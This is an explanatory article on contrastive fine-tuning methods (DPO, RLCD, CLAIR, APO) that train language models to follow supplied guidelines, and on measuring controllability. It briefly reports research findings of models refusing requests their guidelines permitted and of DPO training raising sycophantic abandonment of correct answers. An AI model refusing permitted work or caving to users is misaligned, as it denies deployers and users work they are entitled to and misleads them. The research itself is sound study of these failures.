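# Contrastive training of language models to follow stated guidelines, and the measurement of controllability

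## What does it mean to control a language model by stated guidelines?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given any text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes a response by sampling one token at a time. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then adjust it on far smaller sets of examples or comparisons (fine-tuning).

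A guideline is a plain-language statement of how the model should behave, such as "be concise" or "never recommend a medicine". Contrastive training is a family of fine-tuning methods that teach a model to follow guidelines by comparison. Some methods raise the probability of a response that follows the guideline relative to one that breaks it. Others score the same response under two different guidelines and raise its probability under one relative to the other. Controllability is the extent to which a guideline changes the model's behaviour in the ways it requires and no others.

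Write $x$ for the query, meaning the user's request, $c$ for the guideline (or for a constitution, a set of guidelines that apply together) and $y$ for the response. The model is then a probability distribution over responses, and because it writes token by token, the probability of a whole response is a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, define controllable generation in much the same way, but they also require the text to be fluent and useful. Their example of text that fails this requirement is "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which stays on topic but is barely grammatical.

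Consider two responses to the query "My head hurts. What should I take?" Response A names a common painkiller and its daily limit, and response B tells the user to find a parent or teacher. In a clinic's medical assistant with the guideline "name a suitable over-the-counter medicine and its limit", A is right and B is useless. In a children's tutor with the guideline "never recommend a medicine", B is right and A is a serious failure. A model that answers A under the clinic's guideline and B under the tutor's is switching, which means it gives different answers to the same query because the guideline has changed.

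### Built-in and supplied guidelines

A built-in guideline is one that a developer has trained into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model follows it without anyone stating it. For example, many assistants decline to help a user break into a neighbour's wifi, although nobody has put that rule in the prompt. A supplied guideline is text included in the prompt at the time of use, and the developer has trained the model to follow such text whatever it says. Deployers, the firms and institutions that provide a model to their own users, usually put this text in the system prompt, a block of instructions before the conversation. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game studio whose guideline permits blood and dead bodies in its scripts but not severed limbs.

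A developer would probably not build that last rule into a general-purpose model, which is roughly why deployers want to supply guidelines themselves. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, give the examples of a tutor for young children and a medical assistant. The two need different rules because, beyond the tastes of individual users, each setting has its own public norms and each institution adds its own constraints. Zhang and colleagues argue that training a separate model for every setting would cost far too much. Norms also change after training ends. For many closed commercial models, the system prompt may also be the deployer's only means of control.

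But the model receives the system prompt as text, through the same channel as everything else. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces many problems to this, since a model can mistake a passage in a document or a user's message for an instruction. Its models have a separate control channel, introduced during pretraining, that the main text stream can read but cannot write to. In an ordinary model, any authority a supplied guideline has over the text around it comes from training, not from the architecture.

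Training from written principles goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They used about ten short principles to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful outputs. The model answered a provocative request, critiqued its answer against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers, had it produce two answers to each request, and asked a model which of the two fitted a principle better. They trained a preference model, which scores responses, on those judgments and on human labels for helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting guidelines are built-in, so changing them requires training again. Bai and colleagues concede that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and suggest in a footnote that developers should adapt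 them to a model's intended use and location. Later work on supplied guidelines attempts roughly this kind of adaptation without retraining.

### What imitation leaves out

The simplest way to teach a guideline is to show the model good answers. Supervised fine-tuning does this. The trainer collects responses $y^+$ that follow the guideline and adjusts the weights to make each more probable, which means lowering the loss

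$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y^+ \mid x, c)$$

The loss, which is the number that training reduces, depends only on the good response. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) point out in *ORPO* that it therefore has no term that penalises a bad response. Since good and bad responses to a query share most of their vocabulary and format, raising the probability of one tends to raise the probability of the other. They tested this by training OPT-350M, a small model, on only the preferred responses from a dialogue dataset that pairs a preferred and a dispreferred response for each query. The probability of the dispreferred responses also rose, and sometimes ended up higher than that of the preferred ones. The loss lacks this penalty whatever the size of the model, but the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models, since the test used one small model and one dataset.

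*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, describes the gap as a limit of imitation. Imitation can teach a model anything a person can demonstrate, but not what a person can only judge. The model copies what the expert did without learning why it was good or what to do when no example fits. A thousand example answers would teach the children's tutor to sound like a patient teacher. None of them would recommend medicine, but the training loss would not specifically penalize recommending it, so the tutor could still do so in response to a new question about a sore throat.

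Imitation is still necessary. *What Broke & Why* reports that its search agent needed a round of imitation training before it produced any well-formed output for reinforcement learning to grade. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a now-common sequence of supervised fine-tuning, then contrastive training on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It reports gains at each stage, and larger gains from reinforcement learning when the contrastive stage came first.

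### From a preference pair to a loss

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same query, one marked as better (chosen, $y^+$) and one as worse (rejected, $y^-$). When guidelines are supplied, the record must also include the guideline, because which response is better depends on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore store the guideline, the query, the chosen response and the rejected response together. For example, A is chosen over B under the clinic's guideline, but B is chosen over A under the tutor's.

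Earlier methods turned such pairs into behaviour by a roundabout route. The developer trained a separate reward model to predict the preferences, and then ran reinforcement learning against its scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model and train on the pairs with a single loss. Their method, DPO, underlies much of the later work on guidelines, and the derivation is short enough to follow in full. (They write it for a query alone. Adding a guideline $c$ to the prompt changes nothing in the algebra.)

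Begin with the preferences. Assume that every response has some hidden reward $r(x,c,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,c,y^+) - r(x,c,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a large difference gives a probability near one.

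Next comes the aim of training, which is to make the average reward high without moving too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution is from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x,c)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,c)\big)$ over responses drawn from the trained model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the trained model gives more probability to responses that are improbable under the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the model can drift into text for which the reward estimate is useless, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

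This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x,c) = \frac{1}{Z(x,c)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,c)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words: take the reference model and tilt it towards responses with high reward, more steeply if $\beta$ is small. The factor $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so it is far too expensive to compute, and for a while this made the solution look useless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to give the reward in terms of the model:

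$$r(x,c,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,c)} + \beta \log Z(x,c)$$

Now substitute this into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same query under the same guideline, so both carry the same $\beta \log Z$, and it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Training the model to give the observed preferences a high probability means lowering

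$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x,c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x,c)}\right)$$

For example, suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, partway through training, the log-ratio to the reference model for the clinic's pair is +2 for response A and −1 for response B. A is then about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and B is about 0.37 times as probable. The margin inside the brackets is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, the implied probability that A beats B is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.574 = 0.554$.

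Before training, both log-ratios are zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. A sevenfold rise in the right answer's probability has therefore reduced the loss only slightly. To raise the implied probability to 0.9 at this $\beta$, the two log-ratios would have to differ by about 22. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same log-ratios of +2 and −1 would already give a probability of 0.818 and a loss of 0.201, so further training would change the model less. This is how DPO retains the KL limit. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the limit enters implicitly, through the reference model, rather than through a separate term.

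Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Both pushes act on the same parameters, so the step tends to widen the gap between the two responses but does not always make the chosen one more probable. The size of both pushes depends on a weight that reflects how badly the model still orders the pair. In the example this weight is $\sigma(-0.3) = 0.426$ (times $\beta$), and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate. In their experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as reinforcement learning or better.

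### What a comparison can teach by accident

The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even when both responses become less probable. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554, but the chosen response is now less probable than it was before training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that it can be severe. In training meant to make a model refuse unsafe requests, probability moved from the preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning. The problem arises when chosen and rejected responses are too similar, and filtering out the most similar pairs prevented it. This is a concern for training on guidelines, because someone who wants a pair to isolate one guideline will naturally write two responses that differ in little else.

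Contrastive training can also teach a model differences between chosen and rejected responses that nobody intended it to learn. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the user pushes back. For OLMo-3-7B, the rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, although the preference data contained no overt example of caving in. Most of the increase came from pairs in which one large model had written every chosen response and a much smaller one had written every rejected response. The large model caves in 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate was 0.6%.

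They also fine-tuned the model to imitate the chosen responses alone, which produced less than half the increase that DPO did. The contrast between chosen and rejected responses therefore accounted for most of the increase, even though no reader of the data would have spotted the trait. A model trained on pairs written for "be concise" will probably also learn whatever else separates the short answers from the long ones.

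### Four things to contrast

Each comparison so far has been between two *responses* to the same query under the same guideline. For example, we compared responses A and B to "My head hurts. What should I take?" under the clinic's guideline.

A trainer can instead hold the response fixed and compare *guidelines*. Response A should be probable under the clinic's guideline and improbable under the tutor's, so training raises $\pi(A \mid x, c_{\text{clinic}})$ relative to $\pi(A \mid x, c_{\text{tutor}})$. A model trained only on response pairs under the clinic's guideline could learn to prefer A whatever the guideline, and so fail to switch when given the tutor's. Comparing guidelines rules this out. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information: Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) combines comparisons of guidelines and of responses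 in a single objective, which raises a lower bound on the mutual information between guidelines and responses.

Comparing *queries* can teach a model where a guideline's usual answer stops applying, which pairs for a single query cannot show, however many there are. For example, the headache query and "My head hurts since I fell off my bike. What should I take?" fall under the same clinic guideline and share most of their words. Response A suits the plain headache, but it is a poor answer to someone who may have a head injury.

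In a conversation, the trainer can also contrast *actions*, the kinds of move the model can make next. For example, the model could recommend a painkiller at once or first ask whether the user takes any other medicine. If the clinic adds the guideline "check for other medicines before you recommend one", asking is the chosen action and recommending a painkiller at once is the rejected one, however well written the recommendation is. Both are still strings of text, so the DPO formula applies unchanged, but whether the action was a good one may only become clear a few turns later.

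### Judges and win rates

It is fairly easy to check whether a response follows a guideline like "Name a suitable medicine and its limit", but most guidelines in this literature are more like "Be friendly", which is harder to check. Researchers therefore rely on a judge, either a person or, more often, another language model, to decide whether a response follows a guideline or which of two responses follows it better. A model's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons in which the judge prefers its response to another model's.

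Fränken and colleagues used GPT-4 in this role, giving it a constitution and two responses and asking which response fitted better. They shuffled the order of the responses to counter any preference for position. They also countered any preference for length by calculating one win rate for cases where the new model's response was longer than its rival's and another for the remaining cases, then averaging the two. Their results also show that a win rate means little unless the reader knows the opponent. On queries that test harmlessness, their trained version of Mistral 7B won 77% of comparisons against the untrained base model, but 57% against a version that had already been through standard instruction training.

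Bell and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, after training with judges from another developer's model family, and hired 162 people to check how well its verdicts matched human ones. The majority of annotators preferred the newly trained model in 85.3% of comparisons and the judge preferred it in 91.3%, so the judge may have favored it slightly too often. The annotators agreed with one another less often than their majority agreed with the judge. Some of the disagreement among annotators is probably not error, since reasonable people interpret "friendly" differently.

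### Controllability, instruction following and good values

A model that follows instructions well in general can still be hard to control. Instruction following covers any request a user makes, such as writing a sonnet or sorting a list. Controllability concerns how the answer $y$ changes when the query $x$ stays the same and the guideline changes from $c_1$ to $c_2$, so formal measures build on comparisons of $\pi(y \mid x, c_1)$ with $\pi(y \mid x, c_2)$. A model that sends every user with a headache to a parent or teacher, regardless of the guideline, complies perfectly with the tutor's guideline but has no controllability. A model can also overreact to a guideline. If "never recommend a medicine" also stops the tutor from explaining what a headache is, the guideline has changed the answer more than it should.

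Zhang and colleagues found that models refused requests their guidelines allowed and wrote content their guidelines ruled out, even with five worked examples in the prompt. A prosecutor's guideline allowed discussion of bias in how offenders choose victims. The instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B still refused to discuss why all the targets in a case were male college students of colour, because its built-in caution overrode the guideline. A version trained only with supervised fine-tuning wrote a story about a bar with cold beer and glasses of wine for a publisher whose guideline ruled out alcoholic drinks, as the query alone would suggest. Zhang and colleagues' own model, trained on contrasts between responses, set its story in a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea.

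Controllability is also separate from knowledge and reasoning. Liang and colleagues treat it as independent of capability, and remark that a cheerful text is not better than a neutral one by any absolute standard. The better choice depends on what the deployer wants.

A deployer may also want the model to follow a harmful guideline, and a perfectly controllable model will do so as readily as it follows a harmless one, because the definition places no condition on the content of $c$. Zhang and colleagues accept this and put the safeguard outside the model. Under their scheme, only authorised people at the client firm can submit a guideline, and the provider reviews it and amends it where necessary. End users cannot write the guideline themselves and reach the model only through an interface with the approved guideline already in place.

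Built-in guidelines can supply a second barrier, but they can also make a model less controllable. Bell and colleagues gave their trained models a harmful constitution, and the models complied with it in well under 1% of cases, about the same as before the training. On a test of social bias, they supplied principles written to *induce* bias. The original model noticeably complied, with a bias score of 0.302 on ambiguous questions, while the model trained to follow principles scored −0.006, close to no bias. By the strict definition, the training had made the model less controllable on this test, though few deployers would object to that.

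## How does a guideline become a pair of better and worse responses?

The tutor's guideline, "never recommend a medicine", is a single sentence, but training on it takes thousands of preference pairs. For each query, someone has to obtain two responses and decide which one follows the guideline better. The methods researchers have tried differ mostly in where the two responses come from, which largely determines how often the label is right and what the model learns besides the guideline.

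### Sampling two responses and asking a judge

The trainer can sample two responses from the same model with the same prompt, then ask a judge which one fits the guideline better. Constitutional AI made its harmlessness comparisons this way, and the literature usually calls the approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Suppose the tutor's model gives these two answers to "My head hurts. What should I take?":

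- "Drink some water and lie down for a while. Tell a parent or teacher if it still hurts."
- "Drink some water and lie down for a while. If it still hurts, a parent can give you something for the pain."

A judge will probably choose the answer that sends the child to a parent or teacher, but "something for the pain" may not count as recommending a medicine. In many other pairs, both answers will follow the guideline or both will break it, and the judge still has to pick one.

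*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example in which a user who had asked how to ruin someone's reputation wanted to make an insulting claim about a person. Both responses sampled from LLaMA-7B helped the user. The same model, acting as judge, gave one of them a 0.577 probability of being better, which is close to even but still further from even than its probabilities for about 60% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues trained a preference model on labels like these, and it agreed with human judgments of harmlessness 35.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With LLaMA-30B as the judge, agreement rose only to 45.7%.

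Model judges have improved a lot since 2023, and the one Bell and colleagues used agreed well with human annotators. But people and models can both prefer a response for the wrong reasons. In comparisons of answers to clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning responses were systematically longer, and that responses with higher preference scores tended to do worse on safety-critical ratings. A clinic that trained an assistant on pairs built from such comparisons could make it wordier without making it safer.

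### Prompting for opposite behaviour

Yang and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), needs no judge. The trainer writes two versions of the prompt, one that asks for a response that follows the guideline and one that asks for a response that breaks it. The model answers both, and the answer to the positive prompt automatically becomes the chosen response. For the tutor, the two prompts could differ only in a short description placed just before the assistant's answer, "(response without medicine)" or "(response with medicine)". The resulting pair might be:

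- Chosen: "I can't tell you what medicine to take. Please let your mum, dad or teacher know that your head hurts."
- Rejected: "Take two ibuprofen! They work really fast, and you'll be back to your game in no time."

This label is clearly right, but the rejected answer also mentions no adult and is more cheerful than the chosen one, so a model trained on many such pairs could learn to be gloomy. Yang and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping the wording of the two prompts as similar as possible. In their experience, this often mattered more than making the prompts push the model hard in opposite directions, because the model amplified even small differences in wording.

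The researchers tested RLCD on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, with about 40,000 starting prompts for each. They wrote 16 pairs of contrasting phrases for harmlessness and one pair for helpfulness. They trained a preference model on the response pairs, then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning on LLaMA-7B. Human raters compared 200 outputs per match-up on an eight-point scale. The researchers converted these ratings so that the two methods' scores add up to 9 and a tie gives each method 4.5. GPT-4 judged 1,000 outputs per match-up. The table compares RLCD with RLAIF when either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B produces the response pairs.

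| Task | Human scores, 7B pairs | GPT-4 win rate, 7B pairs | Human scores, 30B pairs | GPT-4 win rate, 30B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 to 3.38 | 84.8% | 4.71 to 4.29 | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 to 3.12 | 85.4% | 4.51 to 4.49 | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 to 3.03 | 78.5% | 4.76 to 4.24 | 35.9% |

RLCD won easily when the smaller model produced the data, but most of the advantage disappeared with the larger one. Yang and colleagues ran a further test that helps to explain why, keeping the RLCD responses but replacing the automatic labels with the model's own judgments of each pair. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred the version with automatic labels in 86% or more of comparisons on all three tasks. At 30B, the automatic labels won 54.6% on harmlessness and lost on the other two tasks, with only 36.4% on outlines. LLaMA-7B was apparently better at writing a bad answer on request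 than at recognising one, while LLaMA-30B could do both. Yang and colleagues suggest that a trainer with a good enough judge could make the two responses more alike to get harder examples.

The RLCD paper also tests whether the rejected responses help, by comparing RLCD with a model fine-tuned only on the chosen responses. When a 7B model generated the pairs, human raters clearly preferred RLCD on helpfulness (5.73 to 3.27) but rated the two almost equally on harmlessness (4.51 to 4.49).

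The automatic label can also be wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the "positive" answer may not be the better one, because the model may misunderstand the prompt and sampling is random. Its method generates two responses from opposite prompts, uses the same prompts again to score them, and then trains with DPO.

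### Revising a response that breaks the guideline

A trainer can also start from an answer that breaks the guideline and have a model repair it. The original becomes the rejected response and the repaired version the chosen one. For the tutor:

- Rejected: "Poor you! Have a glass of water, take a children's paracetamol and rest somewhere quiet."
- Chosen: "Poor you! Have a glass of water, tell a parent or teacher and rest somewhere quiet."

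The tone, length and structure are the same, and only the part about medicine has changed. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, call this method Direct Principle Feedback. Constitutional AI had already used critiques and revisions, but only to teach the model to imitate the revised answers. Castricato and colleagues train on the original and the revision directly with DPO, and skip the later step of ranking responses.

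"Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback" tests models on a guideline to avoid a named subject and talk about an alternative. For example, an assistant that helps students apply to British universities must not bring up American ones. The paper calls the forbidden subject a "Pink Elephant" because naming it in the prompt can make a model more likely to mention it.

GPT-4 proposed 200 everyday topics and about 2,500 pairs of competing subjects, such as Nike and Adidas, and both lists were filtered by hand. StableBeluga2-70B, an open model, then planned and wrote conversations that drift from the permitted subject in a pair to the forbidden one, so that the assistant's last reply breaks the rule. The same model criticised and rewrote that reply. At first the revisions often still mentioned the forbidden subject, because the prompt still included the conversation plan, which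 called for mentioning it. Removing the plan fixed this. Automatic filters then discarded any pair of replies in which the original did not mention the forbidden subject or the revision still did. The dataset has 162,000 conversations and took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, after another 20,000 to 30,000 hours of prototyping.

Castricato and colleagues trained two OpenHermes models, both versions of Llama 2, and tested them on subjects that were not in the training data. The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden subject, with and without a system prompt telling it not to.

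| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the instruction had no useful effect on either OpenHermes model. After training, it cut mentions by about half, nearly to GPT-4's level. Without the instruction, the trained models mentioned the subject as often as before, so they had learned to follow the instruction rather than just to avoid certain names. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

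These numbers are fairly trustworthy because it is easy to check whether a reply mentions Adidas. GPT-4 did the checking, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 98.5% and 94.5% of a sample of 200 replies. But the guideline is unusually simple. The researchers leave for later work the question of whether the training carries over to whole categories of subject, or to two forbidden subjects at once. There is also no equivalent of a name filter for "be friendly", so a trainer using revisions for that guideline would have to trust the reviser much more.

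### Contrasting prompts, models and pipelines

In principle, anything that makes one response better than another can supply a pair. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined six such sources in *PopAlign*. For each query, they generated a pair by every method, labelled the responses as better or worse based only on how they were generated, and trained Yi-6B-Chat on all the pairs with DPO. The larger Yi-34B-Chat generated most of the responses. To check the labels, they used GPT-4 and PairRM, a ready-made reward model, to judge whether the chosen response was better in 200 of the pairs.

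| Source of the contrast | Chosen response | Rejected response | GPT-4 agrees | PairRM agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | model first thinks about how to write a good answer | model first thinks about how to write a bad answer | 91.5% | 85.5% |
| Model size | 34B model | 6B model | 88.0% | 73.0% |
| Leaderboard rank | Yi-34B-Chat | the lower-ranked Vicuna-33B | 84.0% | 65.5% |
| Worked examples | prompt shows good answers | prompt shows bad answers | 76.5% | 65.5% |
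| Short phrase, as in RLCD | "helpful, harmless" | the opposite | 75.5% | 56.5% |
| Refinement | second attempt after a request to improve | first attempt | 55.5% | 50.5% |

At the start of DPO training every pair has the same weight, so on average each wrong label cancels out a right one. If a share $p$ of the labels is right, the net push towards better responses is proportional to $2p - 1$. Assuming GPT-4's verdicts are correct, $2p - 1$ is 0.83 for reasoning, 0.51 for RLCD's short phrases and 0.11 for refinement.

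Revision seems to work best when the first response has a definite fault to remove. This may explain why Direct Principle Feedback, which is also based on rewriting, succeeded where refinement did poorly. In an earlier version of the same paper, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at the mislabelled cases and found that the second attempts were often too long and detailed. If the first answer is already good, a general request to improve it mostly makes the model add things. For Direct Principle Feedback, Castricato and colleagues instead started from a reply that broke a specific rule and asked the model to fix that.

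Pairing responses from models of different sizes gives accurate labels, but the larger model's responses may be better on the whole and still have habits that nobody would choose. Checking the labels for accuracy cannot detect this problem. Blank and colleagues found that pairs of this kind were responsible for most of the rise in sycophancy after DPO.

Training improved the model overall, but unevenly. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general benchmark that corrects for length, it raised Yi-6B-Chat's score from 11.8 to 19.0, compared with 16.9 for RLCD pairs alone and 15.8 for training on the source dataset's existing labels. GPT-4 preferred the new model to the original in 64% of comparisons on helpfulness but only 51.6% on harmlessness, which had barely changed. The 2024 version also tested each contrast separately. The reasoning contrast improved helpfulness most and the leaderboard-rank contrast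 improved harmlessness most, while the full mixture scored highest on two general benchmarks. The mixture therefore suits a developer who wants a better assistant overall, but someone with one particular guideline in mind may do better with the contrast that fits it.

### Wide and narrow contrasts

The tutor's three pairs show a trade-off that applies to all these methods. The answers in the RLCD pair are far apart, so the label is almost certainly right, but they also differ in tone. The responses in the revised pair differ almost only in whether they follow the guideline, but this depends on the reviser removing the violation and leaving the rest alone. The calculation for wrong labels also applies to irrelevant differences. If the chosen response is the longer one in 90% of pairs, training pushes towards length with a strength of 0.8, whatever the guideline is.

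D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of this trade-off in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Their method for making pairs, CLAIR, takes a response from the model to be trained and has a stronger model revise it as little as possible. In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table, and GPT-4-turbo corrected the count and sharpened some wording while keeping the outline. They instructed the reviser to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, so the "guideline" was general quality.

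They built four datasets from the same 32,000 queries:

- CLAIR pairs, with Llama's answer as the rejected response and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it as the chosen one.
- "Stronger preferred" pairs, with Llama's answer rejected and a completely new answer by GPT-4-turbo chosen.
- Judged pairs of Llama's own answers, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge.
- Judged pairs of answers by other models, about 80% of whose winners came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

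CLAIR and "stronger preferred" pairs use the same two models in the same roles, one writing the better response and the other the worse, so comparing them separates the effect of a narrow contrast from the effect of a better author. The table shows the average vocabulary overlap between the two responses in a pair, then the best gain in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The researchers used two sets of questions, from June and August 2024. Llama scored about 41% on both before training.

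| Dataset | Shared vocabulary | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Judged, Llama's own answers | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Judged, other models' answers | 18% | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 |
| Stronger preferred | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

The "stronger preferred" pairs made the model worse under both objectives, although GPT-4-turbo had written every chosen response. Fine-tuning Llama to imitate those same responses improved its scores, by 2.45 points in June and 5.05 in August, so the damage came from contrasting them with unrelated answers by a weaker model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that a contrastive loss will use any difference between the two responses, and suggest that many of the differences in these pairs may have been irrelevant. This is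 good evidence against pairing very different responses, at least when the differences come from using two models.

The evidence that revising works better than judging is weaker. Under DPO, the CLAIR pairs did worse than judged pairs of Llama's own answers in June and about the same in August. They did better only with APO-zero, an objective introduced in the same paper. On another benchmark, length-controlled AlpacaEval, the best gain was 7.63 points for the judged pairs and 5.08 for CLAIR. The vocabulary figures show that two answers sampled from one model are already fairly similar, so this experiment did not compare pairs with small differences to pairs with large ones. The gains in the table are also the best of 18 checkpoints from each run, which makes all of them look larger. The average gain for CLAIR with APO-zero was 2.93 points in June and 4.39 in August.

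### Why the training objective matters for narrow pairs

DPO only requires the gap between the two responses to grow. Let $r^+$ and $r^-$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, for the chosen and rejected responses respectively. DPO raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's using the same weight, $\sigma(r^- - r^+)$. If training drives $r^-$ down to −4 while $r^+$ stays at zero, the weight falls to 0.018. Training on this pair has then almost stopped, even though the chosen response is no more probable than at the start.

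Anchored Preference Optimization, or APO, is a family of losses that also specify which way each response should move. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested two of them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r^+) - \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a separate weight for each, $\sigma(r)\,(1-\sigma(r))$. In the example, the weight on the chosen response is 0.25, about 14 times as large as under DPO, so training keeps raising its probability. This suits data like CLAIR's, in which the chosen responses are better than anything the model would normally write.

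APO-down lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers that of the rejected one more. This makes sense when the model is already better than its training data, because making a mediocre "chosen" response more probable would make the model's answers worse. As expected, APO-down gave the best results when the training data consisted of judged answers from other models, most of which were weaker than Llama. With the CLAIR data, it made the model worse.

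Narrow pairs therefore seem to need more care in training than wide ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* found likelihood displacement in pairs of very similar responses, which may partly explain why CLAIR did so poorly with DPO on the June questions.

Narrow pairs can also teach a model to write longer answers. Llama's answers grew by 966 characters on average after DPO on the CLAIR data and by 520 after APO-zero, probably because GPT-4-turbo tended to add material when it revised. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the reviser not to lengthen the answer. *VaPR* (2025), which trains models that handle both images and text, makes targeted edits to a response to create a subtly worse version to use as the rejected response. Its pairs stayed similar in length and style even when responses exceeded 100 tokens, while other methods' pairs became less similar at that length.

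None of these benchmarks measures whether a model follows a written guideline. The lesson about irrelevant differences probably applies to guidelines too, because the loss is the same, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

### How recent work builds the pairs

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used pairs to give small open models a whole character. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including humorous, loving and deliberately malicious ones. A typical line from the humorous constitution is "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered queries with the constitution in its system prompt, and these answers became the chosen responses. The model in training answered the same queries without the constitution, and these answers became the rejected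 responses.

After DPO, Maiya and colleagues added a second training stage that used no contrasting pairs. The model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and they fine-tuned it on these texts. To test how robust the character was, they had the *original* model answer a query, then asked the trained model to "tell me more". A classifier tried to identify the character from the second reply. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after both stages for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B. After DPO alone, the models more often reverted to the ordinary assistant's manner when the conversation contained an example of it.

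The chosen response in each pair is guided by the constitution, but it also comes from a different, larger model, so the student may pick up GLM's habits along with the character. The main experiments do not separate these two effects. GLM 4.5 Air also judged which models' answers were more coherent, and it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as evaluators could make the results circular.

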